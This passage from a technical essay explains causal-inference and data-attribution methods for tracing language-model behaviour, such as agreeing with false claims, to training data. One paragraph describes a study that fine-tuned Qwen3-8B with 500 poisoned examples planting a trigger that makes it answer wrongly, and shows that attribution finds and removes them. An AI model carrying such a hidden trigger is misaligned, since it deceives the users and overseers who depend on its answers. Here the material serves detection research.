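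Take the simplified example in which forum text is "little" or "much" and nobody recorded whether effort was low or high. Let N be the developer's documentation of the training data, which is thin or thorough. Let W be whether an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the developer used any forum text, agrees with a randomly drawn false claim. Suppose that 70 per cent of low-effort developers and 20 per cent of high-effort ones write thin documentation, and that their early checkpoints agree 80 and 20 per cent of the time. The researcher knows none of these four figures. She sees only this table:

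| | Models | Early agreement | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much forum text, thin documentation | 60 | 76% | 43% |
| Much forum text, thorough documentation | 40 | 56% | 33% |
| Little forum text, thin documentation | 40 | 62% | 31% |
| Little forum text, thorough documentation | 60 | 32% | 16% |
| All models | 200 | 56% | 30.5% |

If she adjusts for documentation alone, the gap between having a lot of forum text and having little falls only from 17 points to 14.5, because documentation is a poor measure of effort.

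She can get a better estimate by using both proxies. Among models with much forum text, those with thin documentation have early agreement 20 points higher and final agreement 10 points higher. Documentation itself affects neither, so both differences come from effort, and each point of early agreement corresponds to half a point of final agreement. Early agreement across all 200 models is 56 per cent, the same as in the second row, so final agreement would be 33 per cent if every developer used much forum text. The ratio is also one half among models with little forum text, so moving from 62 to 56 per cent early agreement lowers final agreement from 31 to 28 per cent. The true effect is the difference between 33 and 28 per cent, which is 5 points.

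For proxies with any number of categories, the formula is

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | N, a) · P(W | N, a)⁻¹ · P(W)

Here P(y | N, a) is a row with one entry for each value of N, P(W | N, a) is a matrix with the distribution of W for each value of N, and P(W) is a column with the distribution of W among all units. The matrix must have an inverse, which in the table means that early agreement must differ between thin and thorough documentation at each amount of forum text. If effort had three levels, each proxy would need at least three categories.

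For a continuous confounder, the corresponding condition is called completeness. It requires that if some function g satisfies

E[g(U) | N, A = a] = 0 for every value of N,

then g(U) is itself zero. In plain words, no aspect of the confounder may vary without leaving a trace in N. If effort includes both filtering web pages and training against flattery, and documentation reflects only the filtering, completeness fails. A similar condition links N to W.

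When all the relations are linear and the noise is normal, two regressions are enough. The researcher regresses Y on N and A, which gives coefficients b_N and b_A, and W on N and A, which gives c_N and c_A. The effect is then

b_A − b_N · c_A / c_N

A weak N makes c_N small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the other coefficients.

Proxies that are too coarse for the formula can still be used to test whether there is an effect. If forum text had no effect, the first four rows of the table would lie on one straight line when final agreement is plotted against early agreement, but they lie on two parallel lines 5 points apart. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen turn this comparison into a test that works even when N has fewer categories than the confounder, provided that W has enough categories and the cause takes several values.

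### The same behaviour at an earlier checkpoint

Outcome measurements taken before the exposure sometimes make good proxies, according to *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024). An early checkpoint is similar, because text that a developer adds later cannot have influenced it. But several features of real training runs could make it unsuitable as the proxy W.

Most developers mix their domains throughout the main run, so no checkpoint precedes the forum text. The idea suits data added late in training, such as a final batch of textbooks or fine-tuning examples. Even then, developers test their checkpoints, and if one agrees too readily with false claims, they may remove forum text from the next stage. Early agreement then influences the cause, and because early behaviour can also persist in the finished model, it becomes a recorded confounder. The researcher should adjust for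 it, but she needs a different W.

Early and late data may also come from the same source. For example, a developer who owns a forum site may use its posts in both stages. Early agreement and the later forum count would then be related even among developers who make equal effort. And the checkpoint may come too early to reflect the relevant effort. In the invented example, careful developers lower agreement mainly through examples they add after the main run. If their early checkpoints behave like everyone else's, W is nearly useless, even if it satisfies the independence conditions.

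Another possible W is a different behaviour of the finished model. D'Amour points out that two outcomes with a common confounder can each serve as a proxy for the other. His own experiment with two proxies removed most of the arbitrariness in his estimates. However, forum text must not affect the second behaviour, which is hard to guarantee because training on insecure code can change a model's answers about unrelated subjects.

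Documentation could fail as N in a similar way. Valuing honesty may lead a developer both to document its data thoroughly and to train its models to disagree, regardless of how much effort it puts into curating data. Choosing proxies is difficult and is a research problem in its own right. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) presents methods for finding valid proxies from observational data, including in cases with several confounders and proxies that affect the outcome.

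### Causes as proxies for other causes

Documentation and early checkpoints are both additions to the list of causes. Wang and Blei (2021), in *A Proxy Variable View of Shared Confounding*, look for proxies within the list. They divide the causes into the ones under study, A_C, a group A_X that plays the part of W, and a group A_N from which some function f can play the part of N:

f(A_N) ⫫ Y | (U, A_C, A_X)

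The simplest case is a cause with no effect on the outcome. If encyclopedic text does not affect agreement, f can be the encyclopedia count. The causes in A_N may also have effects, as long as some combination of them has none. Wang and Blei give the example of bread and butter, which give pleasure only together. Whether a person has exactly one of the two makes no difference to her pleasure, but it may still reveal something about her lifestyle.

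Under this condition and two completeness conditions, they prove that the effect of changing the causes in A_C is identified. The result never covers the effect of changing the whole mix, because the remaining causes have to serve as proxies, so it is compatible with D'Amour's impossibility theorem. It also gives the deconfounder a new justification. The two-proxy method normally requires solving an integral equation, which the deconfounder solves implicitly by combining a fitted factor model with an outcome model. The substitute can remain uncertain given the causes, so pinpointing is unnecessary.

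Wang and Blei write that the researcher need not know the function f, only that one exists. The linear example suggests that she needs to know more. Suppose that γ = −10 and that ten times as much forum text adds 2 points to agreement, encyclopedias add 1, code subtracts 1, and the other domains have no effect. The sum of the encyclopedia and code log counts then satisfies the condition, because these counts affect agreement only through their difference, which is independent of their sum given effort. The same data also fit γ = 0, with effects of 4.5 for forums, −1.5 for encyclopedias and −2.25 for code. In that case, three times the encyclopedia log count minus twice the code log count satisfies the condition. A suitable f exists in both cases, but the effect of forum text is 2 points in the first and 4.5 in the second.

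The deconfounder theorem avoids this ambiguity by requiring the fitted outcome model to ignore the same f as the true outcome model. Researchers can't check whether this requirement holds unless they can specify f.

### An outside influence on the data mix

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding*, use the correlations between causes as the deconfounder does, but they estimate only the distribution of the confounder and not its value for each unit. They can therefore work with a finite number of causes and keep overlap. They make up for the missing information in two ways, one of which is an auxiliary variable V. It has to meet three conditions:

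- V ⫫ Y | (A, U), so V has no effect on the outcome except through the causes.
- Any factor model that fits the causes is the true one, up to a one-to-one transformation of the confounder. Miao, Hu and colleagues call this equivalence.
- Among units with the same causes, V reveals all the variation in the confounder. This is completeness again.

Suppose a large forum site blocks web crawlers. Developers who collect their data afterwards get a tenth of the forum text they would have had otherwise, and nothing else changes. The researcher regresses agreement on the five domain counts and on V, which is 1 after the block and 0 before. She finds that among models with equal counts, those from after the block agree 2.5 points more often.

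The block cannot have raised agreement directly. But a developer who reaches a given forum count despite the block would have had ten times as much text without it, and so probably filters less. The factor model associates ten times as much forum text with 0.25 standard deviations less effort. If that difference in effort raises agreement by 2.5 points, γ is −10. The ordinary regression's estimate of 4.5 points for forum text therefore includes 2.5 points of confounding, and the true effect is 2 points.

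So a single auxiliary variable that affects one domain corrects the estimates for all five. Conventional instrumental variables methods would need at least five such variables, one for each cause. But the correction fails if anything else relevant changed when the site blocked crawlers. Later models are usually more capable, and developers' habits change from year to year, so simply comparing models from before and after the block is unconvincing. A site that licensed its text to some developers and refused others for commercial reasons would be a better candidate. When Miao, Hu and colleagues gave their simulated auxiliary variables a small direct effect on the outcome, every method they compared was biased for the confounded causes, and none did consistently better than the rest.

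The completeness assumption is another weakness, because researchers cannot confirm it from data unless they restrict the form of the model. It is more plausible when they have several candidate variables.

### When most causes have no effect

The other way needs no additional variable. Miao, Hu and colleagues prove that the effects are identified if enough of the confounded causes are null, meaning that they have no effect on the outcome, even if nobody knows which ones. With |C| confounded causes and q hidden factors, the number of confounded causes that do have an effect must be at most

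(|C| − q)/2

This is slightly stricter than requiring half of them to be null. Equivalence and completeness must hold here too. For a linear factor model, equivalence requires each hidden factor to influence at least three causes, so confounders of only one or two causes are excluded.

With five domains and one hidden factor, at most two domains may have an effect. In the invented example, only forum text has an effect. The researcher uses each domain's coefficient from the ordinary regression to calculate what γ would have to be if that domain had no effect.

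| Domain | Ordinary regression | Change in expected effort | γ if the domain is null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 4.5 | −0.25 | −18 |
| Encyclopedias | −2.5 | 0.25 | −10 |
| Code | −1.25 | 0.125 | −10 |
| Books | −1.25 | 0.125 | −10 |
| Academic papers | −2.5 | 0.25 | −10 |

Each null domain gives the true γ, because its coefficient comes entirely from confounding. Four of the five domains give −10, so the researcher uses that value, and the effect of forum text is 4.5 − 0.25 × 10 = 2 points. With real data the values would not match exactly, so Miao, Hu and colleagues use a robust regression that treats the active causes as outliers.

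The table also supports a weaker conclusion that does not assume most domains have no effect. If no domain had any effect, all five values would match. They differ, so at least one domain affects agreement if the factor model is right.

The method can give a badly wrong answer if the active domains have effects in proportion to their loadings. Suppose encyclopedias and academic papers each subtract a point from agreement and books subtract half a point. These three domains now imply a γ of −14, while code still implies −10 and forums −18. The three matching values are all wrong, and the researcher would conclude that forum text adds 1 point instead of 2. Something like this could easily happen, since careful developers may choose these domains because they make models less agreeable.

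The assumption that most domains have no effect is most credible for a narrow behaviour with a recognisable source. For example, hardly any web domain contains the greeting "Happy Monday!", so most domains probably have little influence on how often a model writes it. The assumption is less credible for agreement with false claims, because extra text of almost any kind can make a model more capable, and a more capable model may recognise more falsehoods. It is even less plausible for facts within one model, because any source that states a fact can help the model learn it. Small effects can be enough to violate the assumption and bias the estimates, as two extra causes with a fifth of the main effect did in one simulation by Miao, Hu and colleagues.

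Splitting the data into thousands of narrow domains may increase the proportion that are null. But only confounded domains count towards the majority, and each additional hidden factor reduces the number of them that are allowed to have an effect.

Miao, Hu and colleagues applied both methods to a data set about the size of the invented one, with the body weights of 227 mice as the outcome and the activity of 17 genes as the causes. Five genetic markers served as auxiliary variables. With one hidden factor, the auxiliary-variable method found significant effects for eight genes and the null-cause method for five, but a statistical test rejected the one-factor model. With two factors, four of the eight effects and two of the five remained significant, and with three factors none did. A researcher with 200 models would also have to choose the number of hidden factors, and her conclusions could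 depend on that choice just as much.

### Hidden groups

Some confounders take only a few values. For example, each developer might have used one of a few hidden teacher models, or none. In such cases, Saha, Bates and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning*, treat the data as a mixture of groups and try to separate them. Their method requires at least three measurements that are independent of each other within each group. On each measurement, the groups' distributions must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The joint distribution of the measurements then determines the groups, apart from their labels.

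The procedure first calculates each unit's probability of belonging to each group. It then fits a separate relation between cause and outcome for each group, weighting units by those probabilities, and averages the results over the population. Unlike the two-proxy method, it does not require the researcher to decide which proxy may influence the cause and which may influence the outcome.

For the hidden teacher, the three measurements might be a model's stock phrases, its formatting habits and the wording of its refusals. These would have to be unrelated among models with the same teacher. This condition could fail if larger students copy all three more faithfully.

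Three causes can take the place of the three proxies. D'Amour's binary example meets that requirement, but its effect is still not identified, so Saha and colleagues must also restrict the outcome. Within each group, they require the average outcome to be a weighted sum of known functions of the causes. Three yes-or-no causes have eight possible combinations, so there are eight average outcomes to fit. If the effects are additive, there are also eight unknowns, an intercept and three effects for each of two groups. Adding one interaction to each group makes ten unknowns, and the solution is no longer unique. The result therefore depends on the assumed shape of the outcome, as in Imai and Jiang's additive example.

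Saha and colleagues tried the proxy version on data about smoking in pregnancy and birth weight. The hidden confounder was the family's social position, and the proxies were family income and each parent's years of education. The data suggested three groups, which they interpret as disadvantaged, middle and advantaged families. The table gives the estimated effects of smoking.

| Group | Coefficient for smoking | Standard deviation |
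|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0224 | 0.0167 |
| 2 | −0.0273 | 0.0281 |
| 3 | −0.0241 | 0.0168 |

They conclude that smoking lowers birth weight in all three groups. The signs of the estimates agree with earlier research, but all the estimates are within 1.5 standard deviations of zero, so the evidence within any one group is weak. The independence condition is also doubtful, because people often choose partners with similar schooling, even within a social class.

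The method needs a lot of data in the worst case. The guaranteed error in the average effect shrinks in proportion to

n^(−b/(2b + 7d))

where n is the number of units, d the number of dimensions in each measurement, and b the smoothness of the measurements' distributions. With d = 1 and b = 2, halving this guarantee takes about 45 times as many units. The actual error may shrink faster, but the guarantee offers little reassurance to someone with 200 models.

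### Reporting a range

A researcher who trusts none of these assumptions can report how much the effect could vary. In *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, Zheng, D'Amour and Franks (2021) assume their factor model is correct, apart from harmless transformations of the hidden variable. The only remaining unknown is the copula that D'Amour isolated, which links the confounder to the outcome. They recommend a normal copula, which suits confounders that push the outcome steadily in one direction.

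For a linear model with one hidden factor, the true effect of moving from one mix to another lies within

β̂ ± s · √R² · |Δu| / sd(U | a)

Here β̂ is the ordinary regression's estimate of the effect, s is the standard deviation of the outcome among units with identical causes, and R² is the share of that variation that the confounder explains. Δu is the difference in the expected confounder between the two mixes, and sd(U | a) is the standard deviation of the confounder given the causes. The researcher can estimate everything except R², which cannot exceed 1. With a single cause the range would have no limit, because the researcher could not estimate from the data how closely the cause follows the confounder.

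In the invented example, s is 10 points. Multiplying the amount of forum text by ten changes expected effort by 0.25, and the remaining uncertainty about effort is 0.35. The range for forum text is therefore 4.5 ± 7.1√R². The table compares it with the ranges for two other changes.

| Share of remaining variation due to effort (R²) | Ten times as much forum text | Ten times as much forum and encyclopedic text | Whole mix changes as with one standard deviation more effort |
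|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | −10.8 |
| 5% | 2.9 to 6.1 | 2.0 | −16.3 to −5.2 |
| 12.5% (true value) | 2.0 to 7.0 | 2.0 | −19.5 to −2.0 |
| 25% | 1.0 to 8.0 | 2.0 | −23.1 to 1.6 |
| 100% | −2.6 to 11.6 | 2.0 | −35.5 to 14.0 |

The researcher could write, "Ten times as much forum text raises agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points if curation effort explains at most an eighth of the variation among models with the same data mix. Effort would have to explain about 40 per cent of that variation for the effect to be zero."

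She can defend the limit of an eighth by comparing effort with a recorded variable. If parameter count explains 6 per cent of the remaining variation, she might argue that effort is unlikely to explain more than twice as much. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of comparison calibration. She still has to make a judgement, but readers who think effort matters more can look up the range for a higher limit.

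The ordinary regression's estimate is always the midpoint of the range, so no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error. Zheng and colleagues see this as consistent with Grimmer and colleagues' finding that the deconfounder cannot outperform ordinary regression in general. A researcher with further beliefs about the effects can choose a different point within the range. Geneticists, for example, expect most genetic markers to have small effects. For forum text, choosing the γ with the smallest sum of squared effects would give 1.4 points, while assuming that most domains have no effect gives 2.

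Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the more precisely the causes pinpoint the confounder, the less precisely the data determine the effect. In the invented example, this is true of changes to the whole mix but not of changes to one domain. Going from five domains to 500 with similar loadings narrows the range for forum text. For a change to the whole mix that follows effort, it widens the range from 25 points on either side to 264, which is too wide to limit an agreement rate at all.

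These ranges leave out sampling error. With 200 independent models and five domains, the estimate for forum text has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the range of 2 to 7 widens to roughly 0.2 to 8.8 at the 95 per cent level. If families of related models reduce the sample to the equivalent of 36 independent ones, the standard error is above 2 points and the widened range includes zero. A hidden single-cause confounder could also move the true effect outside the range, whatever limit she places on R², because the factor model does not contain it.

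## Checking an attribution by retraining

Suppose a researcher can conclude only that ten times as much forum text adds between 2 and 7 points of agreement. She can narrow that range by training models herself. If she randomly assigns how much forum text each model gets, curation effort can no longer confound the comparison, and she doesn't have to guess how much of the variation it explains. But she has to pay for the training runs and can usually afford only small models, and some features of training data can't be changed without changing others.

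### Random subsets of examples

In 2022 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels, which apply the lottery to single training examples. The procedure draws many random subsets of a training set, trains a model on each, and records one behaviour, such as how confidently the model classifies a particular photograph. A regression then predicts that behaviour from the contents of the subset S:

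Y(S) ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[i ∈ S]

The term 1[i ∈ S] is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ estimates how much including example i changes the behaviour, averaged over random choices of the other examples. This is an ordinary regression, and it needs no adjustment because the subsets are drawn at random.

The same line of work produced the linear datamodeling score, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, describe as a test of whether an attribution predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. For each subset, one adds up the scores that a method gave to its examples. The sums give a predicted ranking of the retrained models, and the Spearman correlation compares it with the actual ranking:

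ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of retrained models and d is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank. If the method ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and retraining gives 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the score is 0.8.

The score depends only on ranks, so a method that triples every effect is not penalized. A confounded attribution can also score well. In the invented example with five domains, the ordinary regression gets every effect wrong by between 1.25 and 2.5 points. If somebody retrained models with independent log counts of equal spread, the regression's predictions would still have a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results, apart from noise. A high score therefore shows that an attribution contains real information, but its estimated effects can still be badly wrong.

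### Random mixtures of domains

Randomising over domains takes fewer training runs than randomising over examples, because there are far fewer domains. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, treat the search for a good data mix as an attribution problem of this kind. They train small models on randomly drawn mixes, regress performance on the domains' shares, and interpret each coefficient as a domain's contribution compared with the average domain. Their main corpus contains 200 billion tokens of web text, divided into 24 domains by topic or 288 by topic and format.

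A random draw does not guarantee a precise answer. Earlier methods drew the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard source of random proportions. *LinMix* puts the domains in a random order and adds as much of each as its limit allows until the mix is complete, then reverses the order for the next model. The limit ensures that the final model's 32 billion training tokens include no repeated text, so a domain with 4 per cent of the corpus can supply at most about 25 per cent of a mix. Nearly every domain is either at its limit or absent, which gives the regression strong contrasts between mixes.

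The difference was large with 288 domains and 1,024 models of 60 million parameters. Dirichlet mixes had to stay close to the corpus's natural proportions to respect the limits, and loss on the HellaSwag benchmark varied only a fifth as much among them as among mixes from the wider draw. No regression on the Dirichlet mixes predicted held-out models with a rank correlation above 0.39. With the wider draw, a plain linear regression did about as well as the best nonlinear one. Baniecki and colleagues then trained billion-parameter models on the mixes that each method recommended. The model trained on their method's mix reached 61.5 per cent on HellaSwag, compared with 55.0 for the best rival and 54.1 for the natural mix. They trained only one model per mix, so chance differences between runs could account for some of that gap. The comparison also tests the 288 coefficients together, so it is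 weak evidence about the size of any one.

#### Cost and scale

The compute needed depends on the size of the small models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 512 models that Baniecki and colleagues trained for one set of 24-domain mixes took about half the compute of one final model. The 1,024 models for 288 domains took nearly four times as much as a final model. Training the 512 models at full size would have taken about a thousand times more compute.

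Using small models in place of large ones assumes that mixes keep roughly the same order when the model grows, as the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out. *Olmix* (2026) tested this by training small models and billion-parameter models on the same mixes. Models of a million parameters were unreliable, with a correlation of 0.73, while models of 30 million reached a rank correlation of about 0.90. That is good enough for choosing a mix, but the size of the effects can still change with the size of the model, even if the order of the mixes stays the same.

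Scale also matters when the mix changes during training, as it does in *RegMix-D* (2026). A schedule planned entirely from small models' losses gave lower average accuracy than one that responded to the large model's own losses. The paper attributes this to differences in how small and large models learn. A mix chosen using small models can also do worse than the natural mix. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' comparisons, an older method called RegMix used 100-million-parameter models to choose a mix for school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on that mix solved 13.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, against 21.4 per cent with the natural mix. The cause could be the way RegMix draws its mixes, its regression or the change of scale.

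Some behaviours may not appear at small scale. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, for example, emergent misalignment appeared reliably only in very large open models.

#### What a domain brings with it

When researchers choose at random which domains to add to the training data, all the features of a domain vary together. Forum posts, for example, are shorter and more argumentative than encyclopedia articles and contain more questions. An experiment that adds forum text shows the effect of that text as a whole, but not whether its tone or its topics are responsible. To separate the two, researchers would have to sample posts by tone within each topic, and some topics might have hardly any polite posts.

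The estimated average effect of a data source depends on how the training mixes are drawn. If books have a stronger effect when encyclopedias are present, their estimated effect depends on how much encyclopedic text the drawn mixes contain. Extreme mixes make the estimates precise, but an effect averaged over them may differ from the effect in the mixes that developers use.

### Predicting the effect without retraining

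To attribute one answer to one document in a large corpus, researchers need an approximation to retraining. The best known is the influence function, which estimates where training would have ended without example x:

θ₋ₓ ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

Here θ is the trained model's weights, N is the number of examples, ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how steeply the loss rises around the solution. The next step is to calculate how this change in the weights affects the behaviour.

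Suppose a "model" is a single number fitted by least squares to the data 0, 2, 4 and 10. The fitted value is the mean, 4. Without the 10, it would be 2. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the last point is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5 instead of 2. The error would be much smaller with thousands of points, because each would move the solution only slightly.

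Neural networks pose a more serious problem. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions for a small error: the loss must be strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point), H must be positive definite, and training must have converged. Language models typically meet none of them.

#### Methods that answer different questions

Attribution methods often rank the same examples differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that many methods estimate different counterfactuals, whereas researchers usually attribute the disagreement to approximation error. An example's influence depends on which behaviour is measured, how the example is changed, and how that change is turned into a new model. They tested this on a clothing-image classifier simple enough that they could compute the different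 effects accurately. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of examples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| What differs | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, or lead over the strongest wrong answer | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss, or raw score of the right answer | 0.41 |
| Change to the example | Removal, or a very small extra weight | 0.98 |
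| Change to the example | Removal, or a larger extra weight | 0.77 |
| Process | One training step, or five | 0.96 |
| Process | One training step, or the influence-function response | 0.04 |

A tau of 0.04 means that the two rankings agree on 52 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. Improving either approximation would not make the rankings agree.

How behaviour was measured also mattered when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 science questions. Of these, 500 were poisoned to teach the model to answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. They ranked the examples with TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints. When they measured behaviour by the loss on the whole response, 57 per cent of the top-ranked 5 per cent were poisoned examples. When they used the score of the answer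 letter alone, the figure was 95 per cent. Retraining without the top tenth of that second ranking cut the trigger's success rate from 81 per cent to about 5 per cent, the same as after removing exactly the poisoned examples.

Attribution methods often disagree in other cases too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with each other, and the level of agreement depended on the task. The comparison involved no retraining, so it doesn't show which rankings predict real effects.

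### Tests with known sources

Checking attributions against invented facts takes less compute than retraining, since a model can have learned these facts only from the documents that state them. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark on this idea. In one task, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up computer functions that each return a fixed value. They varied the number of documents per fact and, in some versions, added distractors, which are documents worded like the test question but about an unrelated function. An attribution method's recall is the share of a fact's N supporting documents that the method ranks in its top N.

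Redundancy lowered the recall of the gradient-based methods. Recall for TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. Recall for EK-FAC, a version of the influence function, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK's recall was close to zero throughout. BM25, a search formula that only matches words, did well because the function names were distinctive.

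Part of the problem lay in the loss. If p is the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log odds

so a token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence gets a hundredth of the weight. A fact the model has learned well consists of such tokens. Yu and colleagues switched to the log odds and averaged only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They also tried the new loss on an existing benchmark of real facts, where they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. At the largest removal, accuracy fell by 40 per cent with the new version of TRAK, compared with 8 per cent before.

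Recall and retraining can still give different results. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model would not know the fact if all 50 were removed. A test that removes one document at a time might therefore give no credit to any of the documents, whereas recall counts them all.

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) directly compared the known origins of training data with the effects of retraining. They studied models that make predictions from tables and learn entirely from artificial data. Their generator produced 5,000 training tasks and recorded how it made each one, including whether it had added missing values, a confounder or a misleading shortcut. They ranked the tasks by influence function, removed some, retrained from scratch, and measured performance on 22 real data sets by ROC-AUC, for which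 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Removing the top-ranked 5 per cent of tasks lowered the average by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four draws, and removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003. The effect is small but in the direction the attribution predicts. At 10 per cent, removing the top-ranked tasks lowered the average by 0.008 more than removing random tasks did.

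Retraining ranked the methods differently from the records of origin. For a behaviour involving shortcuts, shortcut tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5 per cent as in the data overall, and 1.60 times as common in the influence function's. But when Bouadi and colleagues removed the top-ranked shortcut tasks and retrained, removing the influence function's choices did 0.030 more damage than removing random shortcut tasks, while removing TracIn's did 0.023 more. A method can therefore be better at finding data of a relevant kind without being better at finding the data that matter most. The generator's mechanisms also tend to occur together, so Bouadi and colleagues do not take a mechanism's frequency among the top tasks as proof that it caused the behaviour. The same caution applies to correlated domain counts.

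Retraining checks on language models are often much smaller. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, retrained GPT-2-style models without the training text that each of several methods had selected for four generated sentences. Removing their own method's selections raised the loss on those sentences most, but four sentences are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

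### The order of the training batches

Developers usually shuffle the training data before dividing them into batches, so an ordinary training run already goes through the texts in random order. Lesci and colleagues use this order to measure memorisation, which they define as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. They need only saved checkpoints, the texts, and the step at which the model trained on each text.

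The method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. Let Ȳ_c(g) be the average log-likelihood at checkpoint c of the texts used at step g, and Ȳ_c(∞) the average for texts never used. The estimate is

τ = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_g₋₁(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_g₋₁(∞)]

Suppose a batch's average log-likelihood rises from −5,100 just before the model trains on it to −5,020 afterwards. Over the same steps, the average for held-out texts rises from −5,090 to −5,030. The batch gained 80 and the held-out texts gained 60, so memorisation accounts for the remaining 20.

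The subtraction is valid if, without training on the batch, the batch's average would have changed by as much as the held-out average, and if training on the batch has no effect before it happens. The first condition is weaker than requiring the two sets of texts to be alike, because a fixed difference in difficulty cancels out.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, models had forgotten many early batches and memorised the last ones most strongly. Results from models of 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the largest model well, which suggests that small-scale experiments can be useful for studying this behaviour.

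*Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, had concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, because memorised sequences were spread across the batches as if they occurred at random at a constant rate. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies differ because they measure and analyse memorisation differently. That would be another case of the mismatch Li and colleagues describe.

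Another advantage of the batch design is that it measures effects in one particular model, whereas datamodels average over many training runs and so describe a type of model. But the design cannot easily explain a broad behaviour such as agreeing with false claims, because the subtraction removes anything the model learns from a batch that helps equally with held-out texts. One could instead relate changes in the model's agreement with false claims between checkpoints to the amount of forum text it trained on in each interval, but shuffling makes those amounts almost equal. The Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 batches apart, or about a million sequences. If forums supply a tenth of the data, their share would vary by chance by only about 0.03 percentage points from one interval to the next.

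### A proposed test of the substitute confounder

The following design is a proposal for comparing the deconfounder with randomised retraining of neural networks:

1. Draw a hidden value z for each of 512 small models. Let it shift the log token counts of five domains, with independent noise added to each count, and let it also set part of the recipe, such as the number of final-stage examples that correct a mistaken user. A neutral filler domain keeps the total number of tokens constant.
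2. Train the models and measure a behaviour that small models can show, such as how much more probable they find an agreeing continuation than a disagreeing one.
3. Train 512 more models on the same data mixes, but shuffle the recipes among them at random.
4. Give the analysts the first set's counts and behaviour, together with two noisy readings of z to serve as proxies. They must submit their estimates before seeing z or the second set.

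Shuffling the recipes breaks the link between mix and recipe but keeps every mix in the first set, so the two sets can be compared on the same mixes even if effects are not additive. Training the 1,024 models, at 30 million parameters and a billion tokens each, would take about as much compute as training one of Baniecki and colleagues' billion-parameter models.

The table shows what each method would estimate, given plenty of data, if the effects were those of the invented example.

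| Method | Effect of forum text | Effect of encyclopedic text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| Deconfounder, all causes, light penalty | 3.9 | −1.9 |
| Deconfounder, one cause at a time | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Two proxies | 2.0 | 0 |
| Adjustment for the true z | 2.0 | 0 |
| Retraining with shuffled recipes | 2.0 | 0 |

The one-cause version of the deconfounder gets forum text exactly right but encyclopedic text wrong. A test on forum text alone would have made the method look perfect, so the comparison should cover every domain and changes to the whole mix. It should score the size of the errors, because estimates can have a high rank correlation with the true effects and still be far off. With the noise assumed in the earlier example, each estimate from 512 models would have a standard error of about half a point, so the regression's error of 2.5 points would be easy to detect.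 A pilot would have to measure how noisy real small models are.

Two of the comparisons check the test itself. If adjusting for the true z fails to match the retrained models, the outcome formula is wrong or something else differs between the two sets, and the result can't be used to judge substitutes. If the ordinary regression already matches them, the hidden factor was too weak to matter. The proxy method's result is a best case, because these proxies are valid by construction and real ones may not be.

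The deconfounder would gain support if its estimates were closer to the retraining results than the ordinary regression's were, across domains and across repetitions with different hidden factors. The advantage should also hold under reasonable changes to the penalty, the scale of the substitute and the choice of factor model, provided the analysts fix the range of choices in advance. The most promising setting probably has many domains and few models, such as 100 domains and 200 models, where Grimmer and colleagues suspect that a correct factor model could reduce the amount of data needed.

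Estimates no better than the regression's would count against the method, as would estimates that depend on settings the data cannot determine. The strongest evidence against it would be cases where adjusting for the true z works but adjusting for the substitute does not. According to its own theory, the deconfounder should fail on a further set of models, in which a hidden factor affects only one domain, so success there would suggest a flaw in the experiment.

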